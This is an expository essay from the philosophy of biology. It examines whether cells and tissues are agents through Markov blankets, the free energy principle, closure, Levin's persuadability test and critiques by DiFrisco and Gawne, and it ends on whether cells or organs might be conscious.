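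Suppose, as an invented example, that a bacterium's surroundings are rich in food 90 per cent of the time. Its receptor is on 80 per cent of the time in rich surroundings and 20 per cent of the time in poor ones. The receptor now turns off, which has a surprise of 1.35. If the internal states still encode a 90 per cent probability of rich surroundings, the free energy is 1.47. Lowering this estimate to the correct value, now 69 per cent, reduces the free energy to 1.35. To reduce it further, the cell has to act. If it swims until the receptor turns on again and adjusts its estimate to match, the free energy falls to 0.30. Kirchhoff and colleagues treat the change of estimate as a form of perception and the change in what the cell senses as a form of action. Friston calls the two together active inference.

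A well-designed cell might do this, but Friston makes the stronger claim that any system with a blanket and stable long-run statistics can already be described as doing it. For each state of the blanket there is a most likely internal state and a most likely external state, so an observer can match the two and treat the internal state as an estimate of the external one. This applies even to the beads. When the middle bead is at $b$, the most likely position of each outer bead is $b/2$, so the left bead's position can count as an estimate of the right bead's.

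Friston and his collaborators are often careful about what they mean by a cell's "beliefs". In *On Markov blankets and hierarchical self-organisation*, Palacios, Razi and colleagues (2020) call this an "as if" interpretation. They compare it to the way a large molecule folds as if it were trying to minimise its energy.

The principle also does not exclude the marble in a bowl, which passed Nagel's tests although it has no goal. If small random knocks keep the marble moving, it is usually near the bottom, so a position high on the side is surprising, and its surprise falls as it rolls back. The same description fits a thermostat's return to its setpoint, so it cannot be used to distinguish the thermostat from the marble.

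### Pendulums and riverbanks

Kirchhoff and colleagues illustrate this problem with an example from the seventeenth-century physicist Christiaan Huygens. Two pendulum clocks hang from a beam that can move slightly. Each pendulum nudges the beam, which nudges the other pendulum, and eventually the two pendulums swing in a coordinated rhythm. They influence each other only through the beam, so the beam is their Markov blanket. An observer can work out the motion of one pendulum from that of the other, so each pendulum counts as inferring the other.

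Kirchhoff and colleagues accept this conclusion, but they call it "mere active inference" and deny that it makes a pendulum autonomous. They argue that an autonomous system has a model of how its actions affect its future sensations and selects the action with the least expected surprise, which they call adaptive active inference. For example, an animal that cannot swim has to stay away from the edge of a river without first falling in to learn what happens. A pendulum would be autonomous if it could jump from beam to beam, looking for one whose tiny movements revealed another pendulum.

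The distinction is sensible, but it makes autonomy depend on a model of the future. A pendulum has a Markov blanket just as an animal does. Kirchhoff and colleagues therefore agree, in effect, that having a blanket is not enough to make something the kind of agent that interests them.

It is also doubtful that all cells would qualify. Kirchhoff and colleagues think that all living things do, because a system that keeps its internal conditions steady must be able to choose among possible futures. But a thermostat keeps a room's temperature steady without choosing among futures, and *E. coli* finds food by comparing present conditions with those of the recent past. Nothing in the bacterium's known chemistry represents the alternative results of running and tumbling, although one can describe it as if it chose between them by their expected results. In the river example, Kirchhoff and colleagues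 suggest that natural selection could produce the caution, since animals that went into the water drowned. If so, an animal might inherit a tendency to avoid rivers without having a model of what would happen if it fell in.

### Blankets within blankets

Markov blankets would be especially useful for describing nested agency if small blankets formed larger ones, and Kirchhoff and colleagues argue that they do. In their account, the structures inside a cell have blankets, and so do the cell, the organ and the animal. The larger blankets change slowly and constrain the faster changes in the smaller ones. The outermost blanket does not have to follow the skin. The water boatman, an insect, breathes underwater from air bubbles that it traps with tiny hairs. Kirchhoff and colleagues count the bubbles as part of its blanket because the insect could not survive underwater without them.

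Kirchhoff and colleagues' main argument for the nesting is that biologists can tell organs and cells apart, so each must have a boundary. This is a weak argument, since people can also tell a hill from a valley without there being a clear boundary between them. Kirchhoff and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that nested blankets emerge by themselves, and they cite simulations that address this.

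Palacios and colleagues report these simulations. Friston and Levin had earlier worked together on a model in which every cell carried a description of the finished body and inferred its own place in it. Palacios and colleagues removed the description. They simulated 16 identical cells, each of which could become internal, active or sensory, and each type released its own chemical signal. The signals faded with distance. A cell did not know its type at first, and worked it out from the signals around it, using these expectations:

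- An internal cell should detect signals from internal and active cells.
- An active cell should detect signals from all three types.
- A sensory cell should detect signals from active and sensory cells.

Each cell then moved and released signals in ways that reduced the difference between what it expected and what it detected. The cells formed an internal core, a layer of active cells around it, and an outer layer of sensory cells. Nobody had specified the layers or the number of cells of each type.

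In a second simulation, 16 groups of 16 cells arranged themselves in the same way, with whole groups forming the core and the two layers. Each cell had expectations about its own role in the group and about the group's role in the larger structure. The cells settled their own roles quickly, but their estimates of the group's role took longer to agree. However, Palacios and colleagues simulated the individual cells of only one group and represented the other 15 by averages, assuming they behaved like the first. The simulation therefore does not show 256 separate cells organising themselves on two levels.

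The more serious limitation is that every cell began with the prior belief that it plays a role in a Markov blanket. The signals it expected matched the pattern of contacts that a blanket requires. The cells' positions emerged from the simulation, but their tendency to form a blanket was built in. Palacios and colleagues acknowledge this and do not claim that every system that reduces free energy will organise itself in this way. They suggest that natural selection could have provided suitable expectations. Newman and colleagues' example of embryonic cells that sort themselves by stickiness suggests a simpler possibility, that cells could form layers through attraction and repulsion alone.

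The first group of cells also had no surroundings, so the "sensory" cells in its outer layer had nothing outside to sense. Small changes to how fast the signals faded, or to how easily the cells moved, changed the final arrangement. Random variation in the starting positions did not change it, but cells that started too far from their final arrangement could fail to form a boundary. To show that the simulated group is an agent in even the minimal sense, Palacios and colleagues would need to damage the finished structure and see whether it recovers, as an axolotl's limb does.

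### How common are exact blankets?

In Friston's original presentation of the free energy principle, if the inside and outside of a system influence each other only through sensory and active states, those states should form a Markov blanket. Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, tested this claim in linear systems with weak connections, which are among the simplest that could satisfy the principle, and found that the claim is usually false.

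A small example shows why. Suppose a cell releases a substance whose level $b$ drifts at random. The substance affects a variable $x$ inside the cell and a variable $y$ in its surroundings:

$$\frac{db}{dt} = -b + \text{noise}, \qquad \frac{dx}{dt} = -x + b + \text{noise}, \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = -y + b + \text{noise}$$

The three sources of noise are independent and equally strong. Neither $x$ nor $y$ affects the other directly, and their long-run correlation is 1/3, the same as for the outer beads. But knowing the present value of $b$ reduces the correlation only to 0.2, whereas for the beads it fell to zero. This is because $x$ and $y$ both respond to $b$ with a delay, so they still reflect its recent values, which can't be fully worked out from its present one.

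Aguilera and colleagues found exact Markov blankets only for special combinations of connections, such as those in which the effects of different routes cancel. The free energy principle also requires that certain circulating flows between the parts of the system be absent. In the systems they studied, this is possible only if organism and environment influence each other symmetrically. Living cells depend on asymmetry, since they take in some substances, expel others, and keep their insides different from their surroundings.

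Aguilera and colleagues also raise an objection that would apply even if exact blankets were common. Friston's mathematics describes the average change in a system for a given state of the blanket, and they show that this average can differ greatly from what the system actually does. In one of their examples, the system spirals in toward a resting point while the average change points away from it. The average leaves out the system's history. The average response of a *Stentor* that has habituated to taps and one that has never felt a tap would match neither cell, and would hide the memory that makes them different.

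Heins and Da Costa (2022), in *Sparse coupling and Markov blankets*, reply in support of Friston. They agree that the absence of direct connections does not guarantee a blanket, and work out which further conditions would. But they point out that how common blankets are depends on which systems one expects to find in nature. Aguilera and colleagues considered general patterns of connection, but if each part of a large system interacts with only a few neighbours, most of the terms that would prevent a blanket are zero, and blankets become likely.

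This reply is reasonable because tissues have many local interactions, but hormones, blood vessels and nerves also connect distant parts. Heins and Da Costa have left checking whether realistic models meet their conditions to future work. The disagreement between the two papers is therefore less about the mathematics than about which mathematical systems resemble living things, and only measurements from cells and tissues can settle it.

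Another reply is to define the blanket over whole histories instead of the long-run distribution. Beck and Ramstead (2025) do this in *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery*, conceding that blankets in the long-run distribution are rare even when a system has the right connections. In the example above, $x$ and $y$ are independent given every past value of $b$. This kind of blanket exists whenever the inside and the outside have no direct connection and their noise is independent. The new definition solves the problem of rarity, but the objection about averages still applies, and blankets become so common that we learn little about a system by finding one.

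### A property of the cell or of the model?

If a modeller leaves out the middle bead, the outer beads are correlated and no variable in the model separates them, even though the beads themselves have not changed. A blanket therefore depends partly on which variables a model includes.

In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2021) distinguish two things called Markov blankets. A *Pearl blanket* is a tool for reasoning about a model. Scientists use it to identify which variables are enough to predict another. A *Friston blanket* is supposed to be a real boundary between an agent and its environment. The paper argues that Friston's followers often move from Pearl blankets to Friston blankets without noticing that they need a further argument.

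They draw a matching distinction between inference *with* a model and inference *within* one. A biologist who uses probabilities to study a bacterium makes inferences with a model. This doesn't imply that the bacterium infers anything, just as calculating a planet's orbit doesn't imply that the planet calculates. Inference within a model means that the bacterium itself makes inferences about its surroundings. Only this second kind of claim could show where an agent ends, and it requires philosophical premises that the mathematics does not supply.

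This is a strong objection to inferring boundaries directly from the mathematics, though the distinction between tool and reality may be less sharp than Bruineberg and colleagues suggest. Seth, Korbak and Tschantz (2022), in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle*, see a continuum between the two. This seems right for many scientific models. A cell's "resting voltage", for example, is an idealisation that corresponds closely to something an electrode can measure. A blanket could have the same status if it appeared in the same place in many different models of a cell that used different variables.

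A more sceptical commentary, *There is no “inference within a model”*, argues that neither kind of blanket is the right tool for settling whether a mind extends beyond the body. The same doubt applies to the water boatman. It depends on the bubbles to breathe, but calling them part of a blanket adds no evidence about whether they belong to the insect.

*Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022) distinguishes observing a system from intervening in it. In both small examples above, $x$ and $y$ have a correlation of 1/3. In the bead example, holding the left bead at 3 shifts the right bead to 1 on average. In the example with the released substance, holding $x$ at 3 does not change $y$, because $x$ has no influence on anything else. A boundary that is supposed to separate an agent from the world it acts on should reflect what the agent can change, which correlations alone do not reveal.

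The commentary adds that an agent that learns from its own actions must represent its own boundary to distinguish the effects of those actions from changes that would have happened anyway. It concludes that the blanket is "in the eye of the beholder". On that view, one would look for the boundary in how the agent models itself. Nobody has shown that a limb or a liver has such a model, as a person does.

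### Agents that move and exchange matter

A Markov blanket is normally a fixed set of variables, so it is hard to define one for an amoeba crawling across a dish. Suppose the variables are the chemical conditions at each point in the dish. The amoeba soon leaves any set of points that surrounded it at the start. If it always took the same path, a modeller could choose a different set of points for each moment. But the amoeba turns toward food, so its path depends on what it senses, and no sets of points chosen in advance will keep enclosing the whole amoeba and nothing else.

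Tying the variables to particular molecules does not help for long, because cells constantly replace their molecules. The modeller could instead use variables that follow the amoeba, such as "the state of the amoeba's receptors", and these may well form a blanket. But to define them, the modeller must already know which receptors belong to the amoeba, which is what the blanket was supposed to show.

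Beck and Ramstead developed an algorithm designed to avoid this circularity. It takes measurements of many small elements over time and labels each element at each moment as part of an object, its boundary or the environment. The labels can change, but an element cannot go from object to environment without being labeled as boundary in between. Because a system has many possible blankets, the algorithm favors the labels that give the simplest overall description of the system's behavior.

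They tried it on several simulated systems:

- **A burning fuse.** In the best solutions, the algorithm labelled the flame as an object that moved along the fuse, with a boundary at its front and back. In some less successful runs, it labelled the burned part of the fuse as the object.
- **Newton's cradle,** a row of five hanging balls that pass on momentum when they collide. The most common solution treated the moving balls as the object and the still ones as the environment. Another treated the still balls as the boundary between the moving balls on either side.
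- **A simulated cell** that formed from a disordered mixture of particles. The algorithm could use up to 11 objects and settled on five: the disordered mixture, an early and a later form of the membrane, and a loose and a tight form of the nucleus.

The algorithm's handling of the fuse is a success, because critics had argued that blankets could not describe a flame, whose material changes all the time. Its results on the simulated cell are less encouraging for anyone looking for agents. It separated the nucleus from the membrane, but it treated two stages of the nucleus as different objects, where a biologist would see one nucleus changing form. The algorithm groups elements that follow the same simple rules, so it may divide an agent whenever the agent's behaviour changes, as when a tadpole becomes a frog.

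Beck and Ramstead make modest claims for these boundaries. They write that a blanket indicates only "a possible partitioning of the system into two interacting subsystems". They must then choose among the possible partitions by simplicity, and they do not claim that the chosen objects have any deeper reality. They also do not limit the method to agents, so a flame and a swinging ball count as objects in exactly the same sense as a cell.

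### Is a blanket necessary or sufficient for agency?

A Markov blanket is not sufficient for agency, even in the minimal sense. The beads and the pendulums have one, and an arbitrary patch of tissue can too. Adding the free energy principle does not help, because it lets an observer describe the beads as making inferences. Requiring a system to choose among possible futures would exclude the beads, but also the thermostat and perhaps *E. coli*.

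Whether an agent needs a Markov blanket depends on how strictly one defines the term. An agent does not need an exact blanket in its long-run statistics. A thermostat would still hold a room at 20 degrees if its internal parts stayed slightly correlated with the weather, given the sensor's current reading. In a looser sense, any agent distinct from its surroundings must affect them and respond to them through something, and that something will form at least an approximate blanket over time. But nearly every physical object has an approximate blanket, so finding one does not help a biologist decide which parts of a body are agents.

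To find the agents in a body, researchers have to disturb it and see what it corrects, as they did when they cut axolotl limbs and deformed tadpoles' faces. Some philosophers look instead for organisational closure, in which a system's parts produce and maintain one another.

Pearl's original use of blankets could still help with such experiments, because it can identify the channel through which one part of a body influences another. In the quail embryo, for example, researchers could measure the tension at the front of the disc over time and test whether also knowing the state of the rear improves their predictions about the front. If it does, something besides tension, perhaps a chemical, must also pass between them; otherwise, tension is probably the whole signal.

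## Is the agency of cells and tissues real or only a useful description?

In the 1950s the physician David Rogers filmed a human neutrophil, a type of white blood cell, chasing a bacterium across a microscope slide. As the bacterium drifts between red blood cells, the neutrophil squeezes after it, turns when the bacterium turns, and finally swallows it. It is hard to watch the film without thinking that the cell is trying to catch the bacterium.

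Biologists understand fairly well how a neutrophil chases a bacterium. Bacteria shed short protein fragments, and the neutrophil has receptors for them all over its surface. The side nearer the bacterium binds more fragments. Protein filaments inside the cell then lengthen on that side and push the membrane forward, while the rear contracts. If the bacterium moves, a different side of the neutrophil becomes the front. The neutrophil is an agent in the minimal sense, since it reaches the bacterium despite obstacles and changes in the bacterium's direction. The dispute is over whether the cell itself has the goal of catching bacteria or whether that is only a convenient description.

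### Prediction and control

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought that agency could be both real and a useful description. In his view, to have a goal is to behave in a way that others can reliably predict by assuming that goal. He distinguished three ways of predicting what a thing will do. One can calculate from its physics, as with a falling stone, or assume that it works as designed, as with an alarm clock. One can also take what he called the intentional stance, which is to treat the thing as having beliefs and desires and expect it to act on them. Anyone who takes this stance toward the neutrophil can predict that it will turn left when the bacterium does, without knowing that it has receptors.

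Levin and Dennett applied this idea to cells in a 2020 essay. Chemistry World quotes them describing "a continuum of how much agency any system has" and rejecting the view that humans have real goals while everything else has only "as if" goals. *A response to ‘Biological agency’*, by the science writer Philip Ball, quotes their description of an agent as needing only a structure that lets it use information to perform tasks, beginning with keeping itself alive. It need not be conscious or understand anything.

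Levin has since turned the intentional stance into a practical test, which *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* calls persuadability. An experimenter looks for the method that gives the most control over a system with the least effort and knowledge.

| System | Most efficient way to change its behaviour | What the experimenter needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical clock | Rebuild it | How its parts work |
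| Thermostat | Change the setpoint | How to change the setpoint, but not how the system reaches it |
| Pigeon | Reward and punish it | What it finds rewarding, but not how it stores what it learns |
| Person | Give a good argument | What would convince the person |

For example, a trainer can teach a pigeon to tell videos of dancing from videos of martial arts. Nobody can yet get the same result by controlling the pigeon's neurons one at a time. By contrast, saying that a thermos flask knows whether to keep its contents hot or cold adds nothing to what thermodynamics already predicts.

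Experimenters can steer a neutrophil with a pipette that leaks bacterial fragments. They need to know which fragments attract the cell, but not how its filaments push it along. This puts the neutrophil at about the level of the thermostat. Moving it up to the level of the pigeon would require evidence that rewards or repeated experience can change what it chases.

The test is useful because it encourages researchers to try easy methods that they might otherwise dismiss. This is why researchers tried to train models of gene networks as Pavlov trained dogs. *There's Plenty of Room Right Here* adds that overestimating a system's agency is no worse than underestimating it, because both mistakes make it harder to interact with the system effectively. But the harm from each mistake surely depends on the case. A doctor who tried to train a tumour that cannot learn might delay treatment that the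 patient urgently needs.

The fact that a system is easy to control is also weak evidence that it has a goal of its own. The easiest way to control a thermostat is to turn its dial, but keeping the room at 20 degrees is the householder's goal. Some systems are easy to control without having any goal at all. Someone can get a complete wash by pressing the start button on a washing machine without knowing how the machine works. Similarly, researchers can get an eye to grow on a tadpole's gut by changing the voltage of its cells, although they don't know how to build an eye. Levin would see this as communication with a competent tissue, but the ease of the intervention is not enough to show that.

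Another difficulty is that the most efficient method depends on who is using it. Suppose a future laboratory could simulate every molecule in a neutrophil faster than the cell moves. Its staff would gain nothing by mentioning goals, so they would place the neutrophil with the clock, while everyone else would still place it near the thermostat. *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* accepts that such estimates are "observer-dependent (not absolute)". That is acceptable for an engineer choosing a method, but it leaves open whether the cell has a goal.

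Dennett had a partial answer. He imagined Martians who could predict a stockbroker's every movement from physics alone, including the finger movements that place an order. They might still miss that many other movements would have placed the same order. That pattern exists whether or not anyone needs it to make predictions.

Fulda, in *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, explains how to test for such patterns. A cheetah trying to catch a gazelle would turn left if the gazelle jumped left, and right if it jumped right. More generally, an experimenter can change either the circumstances or the goal, keep the other fixed, and see whether the behaviour changes to suit. The neutrophil easily passes the first half of this test, because it follows the pipette wherever the experimenter moves it. This is a fact about the cell, and the Martians could confirm it too.

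However, the pattern does not show which goal the cell has. The neutrophil will crawl to a pipette with no bacteria in it, so its goal might be to reach the highest concentration of fragments. Its goal might also be to protect the body, and following the fragments is usually a good way to do that. We cannot tell which from any record of its movements. Okasha has made the same point about goal-directed processes in general.

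In *Cognition all the way down 2.0*, Chis Ciure and Levin (2025) look for a measure of cognition that depends less on the observer. They suggest measuring how efficiently a living system solves problems that have too many possible solutions to try one by one. Two laboratories could then get the same result for the same cell, but only if they first agreed on what problem the cell was solving.

### Self-maintenance

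A thermostat's goal belongs to the householder partly because the thermostat does not need the warmth, whereas a cell falls apart if it stops working. Several philosophers, including Álvaro Moreno and Matteo Mossio, therefore base agency on organisational closure, in which a system's parts produce and maintain one another and thereby the whole system.

A cell is the standard example of "closure", which means that the parts of a system depend on one another in a circle. The cell's enzymes make the oily molecules of the membrane, and the membrane keeps the enzymes from drifting away. Other enzymes copy the genes that the cell needs to make more enzymes. All these parts wear out, and the cell uses the remaining ones to replace them. A closed system in this sense can still exchange matter with its surroundings, as a cell does when it takes in food and releases waste. In Moreno and Mossio's account,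 as Fulda describes it, agency is the capacity of such a system to interact with its environment in ways that maintain this organisation.

This account excludes a thermostat, which does not make its own dial, and a tornado, which holds its shape for a while but, as Newman and colleagues point out, does not produce the material it is made of. It also provides a standard of success that does not depend on an observer, since a response succeeds if it helps keep the system going.

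Like other living cells, the neutrophil has closure, but its chase of bacteria fits the account less well. An amoeba maintains itself by eating the prey it hunts. Fulda notes that a neutrophil engulfs bacteria to protect the host, not for nourishment, and doing so often hastens its death. If an action has to help maintain the agent that performs it, the amoeba is acting and the neutrophil is not, although they move in much the same way. Alternatively, the agent is the whole animal, which uses the cell to chase bacteria. Reproduction raises a similar difficulty, because it often shortens the parent's life.

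A liver is a worse candidate for real agency than a neutrophil. It relies on the heart for blood, the lungs for oxygen and the gut for food, and it makes bile and blood proteins for use elsewhere, although its cells support one another and it can regrow after a surgeon removes part of it. Most of its production and repair also happens inside individual cells, each of which has its own closure. The liver as a unit contributes less to its own maintenance than either its cells or the whole animal does. Newman and colleagues also find it less clear how closure applies above the level of the cell.

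Argyris Arnellos and Álvaro Moreno have proposed the stricter requirement that an agent made of many cells must have a regulatory centre, a role that the nervous system plays in most animals. They have a good reason, because a body without a centre might be many small agents that happen to move together, like a flock of birds. When a flock turns, each bird is responding to its neighbours, so we need not suppose that the flock decided to turn. By their requirement, neither a liver nor a regenerating limb is an agent, since neither has its own regulatory centre.

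However, Newman and colleagues attribute agency to two kinds of body that have no regulatory centre. One is *Trichoplax adhaerens*, a placozoan (a tiny, flat sea animal without nerves or organs). Its upper layer of cells can contract extremely fast, which helps it move and capture prey, and the cilia on its underside coordinate their movements much as birds in a flock do. *Trichoplax* is a strong objection to requiring a regulatory centre, because under that requirement each of its cells may be an agent while the animal is not, even though no cell could catch the prey alone.

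Newman and colleagues also cite xenobots, swimming balls of frog cells, for their ability to get through mazes and gather loose cells into piles. They are a weaker counterexample because they do not feed, and nothing they do while swimming replenishes their stored yolk. Someone who bases agency on self-maintenance could therefore exclude them without mentioning a regulatory centre.

Newman and colleagues also write that embryonic cells in a dish can find their way through a maze toward nutrients, but typically move at random in the embryo, where they stick to their neighbours. They conclude that a cell remains an agent by nature even when its surroundings keep it from acting as one. If so, a larger agent can form without turning its cells into mere parts, and biologists cannot tell how much agency a cell has just by watching it in its tissue.

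Fulda has a more fundamental objection to accounts based on closure, which explain agency by describing how a system's parts physically maintain one another. If that description explains everything the system does, calling the system an agent explains nothing more. The rival ecological account, developed by the philosopher Denis Walsh, shows how goals help to explain behaviour but does little to explain what physically makes something an agent.

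Fulda proposes combining the two. Physicists sometimes group systems that behave alike on a large scale even though they are made of very different materials. Biologists could similarly group cheetahs, amoebae and neutrophils by how they pursue things, then use closure to explain what makes such behaviour possible. This is reasonable, but closure would still have to explain the neutrophil's pursuit of something that does not help it survive.

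### Agency by degrees

López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, argue that agency is not all-or-none. They worry that Moreno and Mossio's approach could treat agency as a basic gift of life, without explaining how it could develop from simpler matter. They also reject error correction as a sufficient test, because it would admit flames and thermostats. Instead, they distinguish four conditions:

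- **Autonomy:** the system regenerates the parts that keep it going.
- **Goal-directedness:** it tends to maintain the conditions it needs to survive.
- **Agency:** it also adjusts how it interacts with its surroundings in anticipation of what may happen.
- **Open-endedness:** it can change what it senses, what it does and what counts as success, and so create new possibilities for itself.

López-Díaz and Gershenson expect each of these conditions to leave signs that experimenters can look for, but the conditions are not successive stages of evolution. They would not count the neutrophil as an agent just because it follows a trail. It would have to anticipate something, as some amoebae apparently do when events recur at regular intervals. This stricter definition makes the word "agent" more informative than the minimal one does, but people who disagree about whether a neutrophil is an agent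 may simply be using different definitions.

Watson (2023) suggests that a whole can be more of an agent than its parts if experience has given it new abilities by changing how those parts relate to one another. A tissue would meet this standard if it could learn something that none of its cells had learned separately. Levin's prediction that experimenters can train tissues with rewards and shocks is therefore relevant to Watson's proposal as well as to Levin's own theory.

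### Does biology need the concept?

James DiFrisco, a philosopher and theoretical biologist at the Francis Crick Institute, and his colleague Richard Gawne think that biologists should do without the concept of agency. Their paper, *Biological agency* (2025), mainly argues against the idea that organisms have a capacity for goal-directed activity that neither mechanisms nor natural selection can explain.

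DiFrisco and Gawne accept that organisms behave in goal-directed ways, but they regard this as adaptation in organisms without complex nervous systems. Natural selection explains why neutrophils chase bacteria, since animals with better defences against infection left more offspring. Receptors and filaments explain how the chase works. DiFrisco and Gawne see nothing left for agency to explain. Saying that a wound heals because the tissue pursues the goal of healing neither identifies the molecules involved nor predicts when healing will fail.

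They also object that behaviour alone does not show what a system's goal is. Multicellular organisms tend toward death from many starting points and despite many disturbances, so death would pass Nagel's tests, but nobody calls it their goal. Male antechinuses, which are small marsupials, mate so frantically that they die soon after the breeding season. This may look like a malfunction to a human observer. DiFrisco and Gawne argue that whether the behaviour is adaptive is a question about natural selection, which biologists can answer only by counting offspring.

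DiFrisco and Gawne accept that large-scale properties can affect small parts, as when tension in a tissue changes which genes its cells use, and they do not claim that genes or molecules explain everything. But they see no reason to call the tension an agent. When a bacterium switches from digesting one sugar to another, they would rather say that its chemistry has two stable states than that it makes a choice.

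They also don't think it helps to treat agency as a matter of degree. Flight evolved gradually, but it would be odd to say that the wingless ancestors of birds could already fly a little. This is a good reply to the claim that gradual evolution alone proves that cells have some cognition. But it doesn't show where cognition began, and evidence that a particular cell learns would still count in favor of cognition in that cell.

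Ball replies that DiFrisco and Gawne have misunderstood what kind of concept agency is. He sees it as a phenomenon that mechanisms produce, not a rival explanation to them. Ice melts because heat overcomes the bonds between water molecules, but melting is still real and scientists still need a word for it. He also argues that although natural selection explains why animals get hungry, biologists still have to find out how the brain represents hunger and how the animal responds to it. Similarly, they can't predict which way a particular hare will turn just from knowing that hares evolved to flee from foxes.

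Ball is right that a property can be real even if a system's parts explain it. But melting is an accepted concept in physics because scientists can say exactly when it happens and measure the heat it takes. Agency has no comparable definition. In Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026), Ball acknowledges that there is not yet a proper theory of agency that could guide research. He also uses neural circuits to explain how a fox decides whether to chase, which is the kind of explanation that DiFrisco and Gawne recommend.

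The biologist Sonia Sultan, whose work with Armin Moczek and Denis Walsh is one of the critics' main targets, also thinks they misunderstood. She told Quanta Magazine that agency in her sense results from natural processes, involves no conscious desire or intention, and can be tested. She and her colleagues define it as a living system's capacity to contribute to its own persistence by regulating its structure and activities in response to conditions. They believe it helps explain how organisms develop and where new traits come from, both of which they think gene-centred accounts only partly explain.

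Sultan's definition answers the charge of mysticism, but agency can still look redundant. Okasha told Quanta Magazine that the word is often just "a fancy synonym" for plasticity, which means that an organism can develop or behave differently when its conditions differ. Agency does imply more than plasticity, because a plastic response, such as a plant growing pale in the dark, need not serve a goal, whereas the neutrophil's varied movements all tend toward the same result. But Nagel's tests already describe this convergence, so Okasha's doubt still applies to anyone who claims to have discovered more than that.

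### Which disagreements could an experiment settle?

Henry Potter, a colleague of the neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell, told Quanta Magazine that the best way to make agency scientific would be to work out how to measure its different dimensions. Several of the claims about neutrophils and tissues are specific enough to allow such measurements.

| Question | Possible experiment | Result that would mean yes |
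|---|---|---|
| Can a neutrophil learn what to chase? | Release a neutral chemical just before the bacterial fragments, many times, and give other cells both chemicals unpaired | Only the cells that received the pairs later follow the neutral chemical |
| Can it anticipate? | Switch the source of the fragments from side to side at regular intervals | The cell begins to turn before the source switches |
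| Does a particular part of the cell determine its goal? | Alter one component at a time | Altering one component changes what the cell pursues, but not how well it moves |
| Can a tissue have a goal that natural selection did not give it? | Establish a new anatomy, then injure the animal | The tissue reliably restores the new anatomy |

The last experiment would bear most directly on DiFrisco and Gawne's argument. They say that defenders of agency would have to show that agency sometimes leads to goals other than those selection produces. Unusual behaviour is not enough, because it can come from an old mechanism operating in a new setting. DiFrisco and Gawne give the example of insects that lay eggs on car bonnets, apparently mistaking them for water. Frog skin cells that swim as xenobots may be another example.

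A tissue that restored an anatomy the experimenter had chosen would be harder to explain in this way. Two-headed planarians come close, but they may not need a stored plan to keep regrowing two heads. If researchers could establish many different anatomies, and the tissue restored each one, natural selection would explain its ability to maintain a target anatomy but not which anatomy it maintained. DiFrisco and Gawne could still explain the result by a mechanism, but they could no longer say that every biological goal outside cognition is an adaptation.

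Some other disagreements are about what should count as an agent, and no experimental result would settle them. Biologists can find out whether a liver's parts produce one another and whether a neutrophil learns, but not whether a system needs closure to be called an agent or whether correcting errors is enough. Ball accepts the mechanisms that DiFrisco and Gawne describe and agrees that natural selection produced them. All three expect a neutrophil to follow a bacterium that turns, and they would use the same receptors to explain how.

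## Is there reason to think cells or organs have experiences?

A neutrophil's receptors and filaments explain how it follows a bacterium, but not whether the cell feels anything as it does so. Robinson, Mallatt and colleagues (*Cell consciousness*, 2024) report that most neuroscientists and experimental psychologists think consciousness requires a nervous system and a brain of some minimum complexity. They suggest that it evolved perhaps 500 million years ago and now exists in vertebrates, in arthropods such as insects, and in octopuses and squid. Levin and some other biologists think it is much more widespread, and that the cells and organs of a human body may also be conscious.

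### A patchwork of consciousnesses

*Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* suggests, provisionally, that consciousness comes in degrees and kinds, and that it accompanies certain cognitive processes that spend energy on reaching goals. These goals need not involve movement, so a tissue that restores its anatomy, or a cell that adjusts its gene activity, would have some consciousness, though perhaps very little. A human being would then be "a patchwork of many diverse consciousnesses", of which usually only one can report its states. That one has little access to the others and so takes itself to be the body's sole owner.

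Levin suspects that nothing in the universe completely lacks consciousness, because he sees a trace of goal-directedness even in single particles. But he thinks a rock is probably no more conscious than its particles, whereas the organisation of a living body amplifies whatever consciousness its particles have.

His main argument is that bodies change gradually, so anyone who thinks consciousness appears suddenly should say which smallest possible change in the body brings it about. It is fair to ask them this, but the argument doesn't show that consciousness was there from the start. A fertilised egg also turns gradually into an adult who can talk, even though the egg has no ability to talk.

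Levin doubts that science, which studies things from the outside, can say anything definitive about consciousness, as opposed to what accompanies it. He sees no rigorous way to show that any rival claim is better than his, and the same doubt must apply to his own. In a recent online essay, *A Platonic Space background for questions in consciousness*, he writes that he is not a consciousness researcher and makes no strong claims about consciousness because the subject does not yet much affect his laboratory's experiments.

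The essay nevertheless sets out a more radical view, which Levin introduced in *Ingressing Minds* (2025). He now holds that minds are patterns in a non-physical "Platonic space", which also contains the truths of mathematics. In his account, bodies are interfaces through which these patterns affect the physical world, rather than the producers of minds, and consciousness is the view from that space into ours. Closer To Truth's *Levin’s Ingressing Minds from Platonic Space* quotes him as calling the theory "quite dualistic".

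The new theory and the old one explain a body's many minds differently, although Closer To Truth's summary *Levin's Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere*, which Levin verified in July 2026, presents them as compatible. In the earlier account, cells join to form a larger Self. In the essay, Levin doubts that minds form out of smaller units at all, and compares the body to an ecosystem in which many minds live side by side. If he is right, experiments on how cells join together are about the interface, not what a mind is made of.

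Levin supports the new theory with an argument from mathematics. Nobody can share thirteen stones equally among three people, and no change in the laws of physics would make it possible. He infers that non-physical facts already shape physical events, and proposes that some non-physical patterns are active and have goals. But the fact that thirteen isn't divisible by three only limits what people can do with the stones, and gives no reason to think any pattern has a point of view.

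### Do other tissues have what makes a brain conscious?

Levin also makes an argument that does not depend on Platonic space. Ion channels, membrane potentials and gap junctions exist outside the brain, and many of the genes that neurons use are active in other cells too. He argues that, to the extent that such mechanisms make a brain conscious, we have to take seriously the possibility that other tissues with the same mechanisms are conscious to some degree.

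Rouleau and Levin (2023), in *The Multiple Realizability of Sentience in Living Systems and Beyond*, add that very different things can perform the same function, as when a brain and a silicon chip both do arithmetic. They see no reason why only neurons should be able to support experience.

Tissues outside the brain may be conscious, but finding the brain's mechanisms in them is weak evidence that they are, because a mechanism can be necessary for consciousness without being sufficient. A radio needs electric current to play music, but current also powers appliances that can't play music, such as toasters. Ion channels may likewise be necessary for consciousness but also present in tissues that aren't conscious.

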